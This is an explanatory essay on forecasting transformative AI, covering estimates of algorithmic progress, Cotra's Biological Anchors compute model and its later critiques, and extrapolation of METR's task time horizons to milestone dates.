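
If gains grow with compute, the rate of progress depends on which old method serves as the baseline. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, and never changes the design. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over a dense Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, would stay at 2. With an assumed starting gain of 1,000 over the LSTM, the figures look like this:

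| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |

Nobody invents anything during these three years. The LSTM just falls further behind as the runs get bigger.

Each column is correct when used with its own scaling law. Measured in LSTM terms, effective compute grows 4.1 × 1.63 = 6.7-fold a year, which lowers the excess loss by about 12% with the LSTM's exponent of 0.067. Measured in Transformer terms, it grows 4.1-fold a year, which also lowers the excess loss by about 12% with the Transformer's exponent of 0.093. A forecaster who mixed the two by putting 6.7-fold growth into the Transformer's scaling law would predict a fall of 16% a year and expect every milestone too early.

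In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. If so, their baselines are recent and their figures should contain little of this inflation. Historical estimates that go back to LSTMs could contain a lot, which also matters when estimating how far AI could speed up its own development without more chips.

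### How far to trust the extrapolation

The main weakness of the 3,360-fold figure is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformers tested had 29 million parameters and about 40 training tokens per parameter, or roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times that. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over eleven years that is 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year, so the annual rate varies much less than the total. But when they held the fitted multiplier fixed instead, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

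The fit is very tight, but that is little evidence that the LSTM was well tuned. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better hyperparameters might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Better settings nearly closed a similar gap between SGD and Adam, after researchers had long believed that SGD was much worse for training Transformers. The Transformer's exponent is better supported, since it falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with the same tokenizer and similar data.

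Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 regression, cautions in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the scale dependence might itself change with scale, so an exponent gap measured in tiny models could shrink or widen in large ones. Ho also points out that models' abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with innovations that help only in bigger runs. The experiments also cover designs only up to 2023 and don't include reinforcement learning.

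### Bias in the historical data

Regressions have a different weakness, because Ho and colleagues' formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the estimate. Suppose the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data. Their low losses then make data look more valuable than it is, so the fitted β is too high and the estimated rate of progress, b/β, is too low. But a company with better algorithms may instead decide that it can beat its rivals without a huge dataset, in which case the regression overestimates progress.

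In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden algorithmic quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The real correlation is unknown. One clue is that β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. Taken at face value, this gap means the regression overstates progress about ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, 2.7-fold a year would shrink to 1.12-fold.

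Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. A correction that large also looks hard to reconcile with experiments, which avoid this bias because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets. The most relevant experiment found progress of 1.57-fold a year even at small scale.

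### How much of the progress is data

That experiment also tested whether the improvement came from algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had argued from experience that much of it came from better training data. The regression could not separate the two causes, because a cleaner dataset and an algorithm that learns more from each token have the same effect on its estimates. Gundlach and colleagues ruled out differences in data by training all their models on the same text.

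Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published training method and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The methods ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which collects pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to pick useful text from the wider web. Patel and Han compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests because losses on different datasets are not comparable.

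Over the six years, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain (1.51-fold a year) and better methods a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold a year). Multiplied together, these come to 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 method and data to the 2025 versions of both gave only about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year). Patel and Han describe the two sources of progress as mostly independent, because adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. The smaller combined gain suggests that data and methods overlap more than this description implies, much as the single components did in the ablations.

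The 12-fold figure may not carry over to leading models. A small model has little capacity and benefits a lot from careful filtering, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. The tests also favored web prose. The Pile, which contains many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than OpenWebText, a dataset from 2019. A comparison of datasets that Gundlach and colleagues cite found that most older web collections were within 3-fold of one another, with a claimed 10-fold gain only for a new one from 2024. Much of the gain from data could therefore be recent.

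Patel and Han think better methods helped keep very large training runs stable, a contribution their measure misses. A change that stops a run from collapsing at 10^25 FLOP may save nothing at 10^19. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the similar example of multi-query attention, which saves memory and matters far more in large models than in small ones.

The importance of data makes the past rate of improvement a less reliable guide to the future. Most of these datasets were selected from the same web crawl, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Synthetic data might keep the trend going, but the experiment did not test it.

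### Why falling prices are a different quantity

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 and 0.04 cents with a model released less than 18 months later.

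Entering 13-fold as the rate of algorithmic progress would be a mistake. The price of an answer depends on the number of operations needed to produce it, the cost of each operation and the seller's profit margin, not on training compute. Developers often train a small model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, up to 100 times as much according to Patel and Han, because a small model is inexpensive to run. This raises the training compute for a given ability but lowers the price.

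Competition also affects the price. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because the first company to reach it can briefly charge a premium. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate that reduces this effect by using only open models and also divides out the falling price of hardware, which leaves a decline of about 3-fold a year.

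Even the rate at which prices fall is uncertain. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices and adjusted it for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. This is smaller than the 13-fold fall probably partly because the index follows the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each score. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. This matters for HLMI, which must do every task more cheaply than people, but it matters little for a model of training compute.

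### What to enter in a forecast

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining methods and data, small models | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods without data, extrapolated to large models | 2.1 (1.8–2.6 if the exponent gap changes by 25%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining methods and data, from historical models | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
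| Ho's later best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10 (2–50) |

The ranges in the last column are not comparable. Patel and Han's range is about one standard error from a single experiment, and they expect the true uncertainty to be larger. Ho's is an 80% interval that reflects personal judgment.

A forecasting model that covers only pretraining can reasonably assume that algorithmic efficiency improves by a median of 2.5-fold a year, with an 80% range from 1.5 to 5. The low end allows for selection bias and for the possibility that results from small experiments carry over to large models. The high end allows for gains that small experiments cannot detect.

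Most forecasts need a rate of algorithmic progress for all training, but the evidence for that rate is much thinner because companies publish little about the compute they spend after pretraining. Other studies that Ho reviewed, based on test scores, have central estimates from 3-fold to about 20-fold a year. A median of about 6 seems better than 10, since companies train their models to do well on the tests these studies use, but Ho's range of 2 to 50 is not too wide. If a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute and training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the milestone is 4.4 years away if algorithms improve 2-fold a year, 2.9 years away at 6-fold and 1.7 years away at 50-fold.

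The rate of algorithmic progress should also be lower in any scenario where compute grows more slowly. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, progress was 2.1-fold a year for developers whose budgets kept growing and 1.3-fold for those who stayed at 10^16 FLOP. A forecaster who draws the two growth rates independently will give too much weight to scenarios in which compute grows slowly but algorithms improve quickly. The rate can also be set too low, which according to Epoch AI may have put the median of *Biological Anchors*, a prominent compute-based forecast, more than a decade too late.

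## Turning compute and algorithm estimates into a date

A compute-based forecast estimates how much compute a milestone requires and projects when developers will be able to afford that much. The best-known example is *Biological Anchors*. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), along with a quantitative model whose settings readers could change.

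The forecast's milestone is *transformative AI* (TAI), a trained model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast estimates when the compute to train such a model will become affordable. The AI itself could come later if something else delays developers, or earlier if they find a way to build it with less compute.

### From the brain to a compute requirement

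Nobody knows how much compute TAI needs. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to "train" one. That question has several reasonable answers, which she called anchors. She gave each a probability distribution and a weight. Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of the report, lists these values, which assume the architectures and algorithms of 2020:

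| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
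| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | | 10% |

The *horizon* is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence gets feedback after one sentence, while a model that learns to run a company might get none for months. Training compute is the computation per second of experience multiplied by the total seconds of experience, so a longer horizon increases the compute needed for each round of feedback. In the table, each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the median requirement about 300-fold.

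Cotra also adjusted the anchors by judgment. A direct calculation for the lifetime anchor gives about 10^27 FLOP, which she thought was too low, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The anchors with medians below the medium-horizon one have a combined weight of 30%, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60%. The overall median therefore falls at roughly the medium-horizon requirement.

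She then projected three trends. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

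The result was about an 8% chance that the compute for TAI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

Future designs affect this calculation in two ways. The horizon depends on which training recipe eventually works, and the trend for algorithms has to account for every improvement on the methods of 2020.

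### Distance divided by speed

A simplified version of the model shows what drives the date. Let E₀ be the effective compute of the largest training run today, R the requirement in the same units, and G the factor by which effective compute grows each year. After T years, the largest run has effective compute of E₀·G^T. The lines cross when

E₀·G^T = R

Taking logarithms of both sides gives T·log₁₀G = log₁₀(R/E₀), and so

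T = D/g

D is the remaining distance in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and g is the number of orders of magnitude covered each year. Since G is the product of the annual growth factors for spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, g is the sum of their base-10 logarithms.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. At Cotra's rates after 2025, effective compute grows 1.41-fold a year from higher spending, 1.32-fold from falling prices and about 1.32-fold from better algorithms, which multiply to 2.5-fold, or 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing 11.5 by 0.39 gives 29 years, so the requirement is met in 2049, three years before the full model's median. The match is this close partly by luck, because the shortcut ignores both the faster spending growth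 before 2025, which would make the date earlier, and the limits on all three trends, which would make it later.

The date is very sensitive to the growth rate. A gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years to close if growth is 3.6-fold a year (0.556 orders), and 11.7 years if it is 10.7-fold (1.029 orders).

### How errors pass into the date

Suppose D is 12 ± 3 and g is 1.0 ± 0.25, where the ranges are one standard deviation. A small error in D changes the date by that error divided by g. A small error in g changes it by D/g² times the error. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

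σ_T² = (σ_D/g)² + (D·σ_g/g²)²

The requirement contributes 3/1.0 = 3 years, and the growth rate contributes 12 × 0.25 = 3 years. Together they make √(9 + 9) = 4.2 years.

When only 3 orders of magnitude remain, the same uncertainty about growth contributes just 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 years, because an error in the growth rate has less time to accumulate. Uncertainty about the requirement still contributes 3 years. Both are worth studying when many orders of magnitude remain, but near the end nearly all of the uncertainty is about the requirement.

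This formula wrongly treats early and late errors as equally large. With 12 orders of magnitude to go, growth of 1.5 orders a year instead of 1.0 brings the date forward by 4 years, while growth of 0.5 pushes it back by 12. Uncertainty about growth therefore produces a long tail of late dates. A bell curve for g lengthens that tail because it gives some probability to growth near zero, where the date approaches infinity. It is safer to use a distribution that allows only positive growth and to assign a separate probability to progress stopping altogether.

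Limits on growth stretch the tail of late dates further. For example, effective compute might grow by 1.0 order of magnitude a year for twelve years, reaching the central guess for the requirement, and then by only 0.4 a year, perhaps because budgets have hit a ceiling. A requirement 3 orders lower would then bring the date forward by 3 years, while one 3 orders higher would delay it by 7.5 years.

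Forecasters usually handle such complications with *Monte Carlo simulation*. They give each input a probability distribution, draw one value from each, calculate the date, and repeat this perhaps 10,000 times. The share of runs with a date before 2035 is the probability of reaching the milestone by then. To simulate Biological Anchors, a program would pick an anchor with a probability equal to its weight, draw a requirement from that anchor's distribution, draw growth rates, and step forward year by year until affordable compute passed the requirement or a spending limit stopped it.

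One simple case has an exact answer that can be used to check the program. If D and g are independent, with medians of 12 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 0.25 in their natural logarithms, the date has a median of 12 years and an 80% range of 7.6 to 18.9 years. If the forecaster fixes g at 1.0, the range narrows to 8.7 to 16.5 years. The median stays the same, so a reader who looked only at the headline date would not notice that the uncertainty in g had been left out.

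A simulation can also let inputs be correlated, as compute and algorithms probably are. Suppose physical compute contributes 0.55 ± 0.15 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms contribute 0.45 ± 0.20. If the two are independent, total growth is 1.0 ± 0.25 orders a year. A correlation of 0.5 raises that uncertainty to 0.30. Over 12 orders of magnitude, the error in the date rises from 3.0 years to about 3.7.

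### Which inputs matter most

A *sensitivity analysis* changes one input at a time and records how far the answer moves. Here is one for the shortcut version of Cotra's forecast, starting from GPT-3 in 2020:

| Change | Growth per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5-fold | 2049 |
| Requirement of 10^32 (short horizon) | 2.5-fold | 2043 |
| Requirement of 10^37 (long horizon) | 2.5-fold | 2056 |
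| Physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year | 4.7-fold | 2037 |
| Algorithms improve 3.0-fold a year | 5.6-fold | 2035 |
| Both growth rates change | 10.8-fold | 2031 |

Going from the short horizon to the long one moves the date by 13 years, and raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 1.32-fold to 3.0-fold moves it by 14. The two effects interact. At 10.8-fold growth, the two horizons give dates only about 5 years apart, because it takes much less time to grow by the same number of orders of magnitude.

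Another way to test a model is to use somebody else's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) does this with predictions from a 2022 tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. It keeps Cotra's distribution for the requirement but replaces her figures for prices, spending and algorithms with the superforecasters' medians. This gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, far lower than with her own inputs. Changing either the halving time of compute prices or the doubling time of spending could shift the results considerably.

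When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070, about a ninth of the probability Cotra's model produced from their inputs. This gap suggests that many of them rejected her compute requirement, or doubted that enough compute would produce TAI at all. Changing prices and spending in the model cannot resolve a disagreement about its form. The superforecasters also had no obvious advantage on the inputs, since by 2023 estimates from Epoch AI already showed that some of their near-term figures were inaccurate.

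The study also illustrates a common mistake in combining ranges. The researchers made an aggressive estimate by setting all three inputs to extreme values, each with only a 5% chance of a more extreme value. They made a conservative estimate the same way in the other direction, then treated the range between the two as equivalent to a 90% interval. But all three inputs are rarely that extreme at once. If the inputs matter equally and their errors are independent, the resulting range covers about 99.6% of outcomes. Monte Carlo sampling avoids the problem because it draws extreme combinations only as often as the input distributions imply.

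### What later data showed

By 2026, forecasters could check Cotra's inputs against several years of data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) concluded that most of them had held up well, including the huge growth in data center spending, but that the big error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, while later data from Epoch AI showed about 200%, or 3.0-fold.

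She had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute required to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for TAI, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for a model that nobody has trained, and that TAI might require progress on several separate problems. In the shortcut model, the 16-month figure gives 2043, so her adjustment added about six years. But 2043 is still much later than most forecasts made with current data, because AlexNet's performance was such an easy target.

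To show the effect of the error, Alexander used John Crox's 2025 recalculation of Tom Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson's model, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), extends Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up research. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, and Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers.

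The 3.6 needs some care. Alexander uses it both for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and for the measured growth of physical compute alone. Crox's own figure for the original Davidson model is 2.5-fold, which is also what Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply out to. The higher number may include the faster spending growth she expected before 2025. The two sets of figures compare as follows, with the forecast growth of physical compute worked out from the other numbers:

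| | Alexander | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: physical compute | 2.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Forecast: algorithms | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Forecast: total | 3.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Later data: physical compute | 3.6-fold | 4-fold |
| Later data: algorithms | 3.0-fold | 3-fold |
| Later data: total | 10.7-fold | 12-fold |
| Years to cross 12 orders, forecast | 21.6 | 30.2 |
| Years to cross 12 orders, later data | 11.7 | 11.1 |

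Whether the forecast's one big mistake was about algorithms depends on whose figures are right. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap in Alexander's figures but only about half in Crox's, where the forecast for physical compute was nearly as far off.

Crox's date of 2030 depends on both faster growth rates and a lower compute requirement. Putting the faster growth rates into Davidson's model moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. To revise the requirement, Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. This cut the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for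 slower growth as the cost of leading data centers approached a trillion dollars, and ended with an average of 2030 and scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

The formula T = D/g roughly reproduces these results. Crox put the leading systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP. At 12-fold growth a year, systems would meet the old requirement in 8.3 years, in 2033, and the new one in 4.9 years, in late 2029.

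The 3.0-fold figure for algorithms is disputed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, including gains from training after pretraining. This measures how fast others can catch up with a leader. Catching up may be much easier than advancing the frontier, since a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, so the 60-fold figure would be a poor basis for forecasting when the first system will reach a milestone. But if even part of the faster progress applies at the frontier, a forecast that uses 3.0-fold will give too late a date.

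A more basic limit of this retrospective is that TAI has not arrived, so Alexander was mostly comparing an old forecast with newer ones. The data test Cotra's growth rates but provide little evidence about her estimate of how much compute TAI requires. Even if TAI arrives around 2030, that won't prove her probabilities wrong, because she gave it a chance of about 8%.

### Whether the critics were right

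Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued two years after Cotra's report that it was overconfident, because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress and the halving time of compute prices. He thought it should use distributions that change over time. In Cotra's model, the probability of TAI by a given year was the share of the distribution of compute requirements that fell below the compute affordable that year, so uncertainty about growth did not widen the result.

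The criticism is correct, but distributions alone would not have fixed the forecast. The evidence Cotra cited in 2020, which included a review of six other areas of computing, pointed to halving times between 13 and 36 months. With a 13-month halving time, algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year and the shortcut model gives 2041. A distribution fitted to that evidence would have given almost no weight to 3.0-fold a year. Cotra would have needed a much wider distribution, justified by how few the studies were and how different the problems they dealt with. Hobbhahn also predicted that algorithms would improve faster than the report assumed, and adopting a faster rate would have moved the date more than using distributions.

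The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate model can depend on one or two inputs. He thought the most important was Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the cost of computation, and that the forecast was little more than an assumption that this trend would continue. He also said the estimate for algorithms was based on a single paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

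He was right that a few inputs dominate, but he misjudged which to emphasize. Chip prices changed roughly as Cotra expected, while his remark about algorithms, which Alexander describes as almost an aside, turned out to matter much more. A formal sensitivity analysis could have found the problem in 2020 if it had accounted for both the effect of each input and the uncertainty about it. The compute requirement and algorithmic progress could each move the date by more than a decade, but most of the long report was about the compute requirement.

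Correcting one or two inputs is not enough, because the growth of physical compute and the horizon each move the shortcut date by more than ten years. A forecaster who had corrected only the algorithm estimate would have been closer but could still have been wrong for other reasons. Correcting inputs after seeing the date is also risky, because a modeler who finds it implausible can easily end up adjusting other inputs until it looks reasonable. It is better to write down every input and its range before running the model.

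Some defenders of the report put little weight on its median. *"Biological Anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms and argues that the method is useful for setting limits. On this view, training one giant model with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force route to TAI, and any better idea would bring the date forward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, also thought that TAI would come before 2050. So far the data are consistent with 2050 as a loose upper limit, but such a limit was not much help to anyone deciding in 2020 whether to prepare for TAI arriving within ten years.

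### As the distance shrinks

Growth in physical compute has continued. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year. Training compute can grow at a somewhat different rate, because companies also use their chips for experiments and customers, and the length of training runs, which Cotra and Davidson both left out, can change. Even so, the figure is close to the 3.6-fold to 4-fold growth in the earlier data.

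If effective compute has grown 12-fold a year since Crox's starting point, it is now around 10^29 FLOP, about 3 orders of magnitude below the central requirement of 2 × 10^32. At that rate, it would reach the requirement in late 2029. An error of 25% in the growth rate changes the date by less than a year, while an error of 3 orders of magnitude in the requirement changes it by almost three years. Better measurements of algorithmic progress would have helped a lot in 2020, but they now matter less than knowing how much compute TAI requires.

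Compute data can't supply that knowledge. Effective compute has probably passed the lifetime anchor's median, but this anchor had only 5% of the weight, so removing it hardly changes the forecast. Crox's approach makes more use of new evidence, because it starts from what existing systems can do. Its forecast is also fairly insensitive to the exact starting point. If the systems of 2024 could automate 1% of research tasks instead of 2.5%, the requirement would rise to about 10^33, which would delay the date by under eight months at 12-fold growth.

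The assumed six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% are a bigger problem. Assuming eight instead raises the requirement to 10^35 and delays the date by nearly two more years, even if growth never slows. Davidson chose six largely on his judgment of how AI abilities and animal brains change with size, with very little direct evidence about the upper part of the range.

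## Extrapolating measured abilities

A forecaster who does not know how much compute a milestone requires can instead extrapolate a direct measurement of what AI systems can do. The best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. Biological Anchors uses "horizon" differently, to mean the amount of experience a model needs before it gets feedback.

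### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

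P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

P(t) is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. P is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h·2^(−1.39/β). If β is 0.6, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's success rate on tasks at its horizon averages about 50%, but its results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had little background on the tasks, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire two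 hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less.

METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 50 minutes six years later. That is 10.6 doublings in 72 months, or about one every seven months. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the data up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better.

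### What the trend assumes about design

The forecaster can make this calculation without knowing a model's architecture or training recipe. The trend already includes the effect of every change since 2019, from larger training runs to reinforcement learning, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate any of them separately. If a company switched to a new architecture, the forecaster would plot its next model the same way.

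The extrapolation assumes that future design changes and growth in compute will together raise the horizon at the past rate. Suppose developers find ten improvements a year, each worth 0.17 doublings of the horizon. The horizon then doubles 1.7 times a year, or once every seven months. If improvements become half as common, the trend slows unless they also become twice as large.

The rate of progress has already changed once. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first *reasoning model*. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate. METR (2026) found a similar speedup when it released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. After METR's next update,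 in November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Period | Source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend to mid-2025 | ryan_greenblatt | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| Long-run trend, larger set of tasks | METR | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2024 | ryan_greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | ryan_greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
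| From 2023, larger set of tasks | METR | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Recent models, November 2026 | Faisal | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These periods overlap, and the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. Moving to the larger task set alone shortened METR's estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by about 20%.

Part of the speedup could also come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easy range between about 2023 and early 2025, which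 would have made progress look faster in those years. The easy range can't explain the rapid growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes.

Some of the speedup may be temporary if reinforcement learning caused it. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by moving compute from pretraining, but one that already uses half can only double it. METR also raised the possibility of a one-time boost in its original paper, although the doubling time has kept falling so far.

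### From a trend to a date

To get a date, the forecaster chooses the horizon H that the milestone requires and counts the doublings from today's horizon h:

months = doubling time × log₂(H/h)

From 12 hours, roughly the horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, to a working year of 2,000 hours is a factor of 167, or 7.4 doublings. Other requirements give these results:

| Required horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Months if doubling takes 4 | Months if doubling takes 7 |
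|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 15 | 27 |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 30 | 52 |
| 3 working years | 9.0 | 36 | 63 |
| 10 working years | 10.7 | 43 | 75 |

Extrapolated from February 2026, the horizon reaches one working year in mid-2028 on the faster trend and in mid-2030 on the slower one. Requiring three years instead of one adds 1.6 doublings, which delays the date by 6 months on the faster trend and 11 months on the slower. The forecast date therefore depends more on whether the faster pace lasts than on whether the milestone requires one year or three.

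However, the required horizon is uncertain by much more than a factor of three. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that people usually divide a year-long software project into pieces that take days or weeks. If AIs could divide projects equally well, a system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. An 80-hour horizon is 2.7 doublings from 12 hours, or 11 months on the faster trend. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take a person two months.

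### Where the measurements become unreliable

Cotra published a forecast of the time horizon on January 14, 2026, when the leading measured model was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for the faster recent trend and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, so one more doubling by December would reach her median. By early March she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

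But the 12-hour estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach a working year in 34 months if it started at the low end and 20 months if it started at the high end. METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the model well. Only 19 of the software engineering tasks took people longer than 8 hours by METR's estimates, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, we can't tell from the data at what length its success rate falls to 50%.

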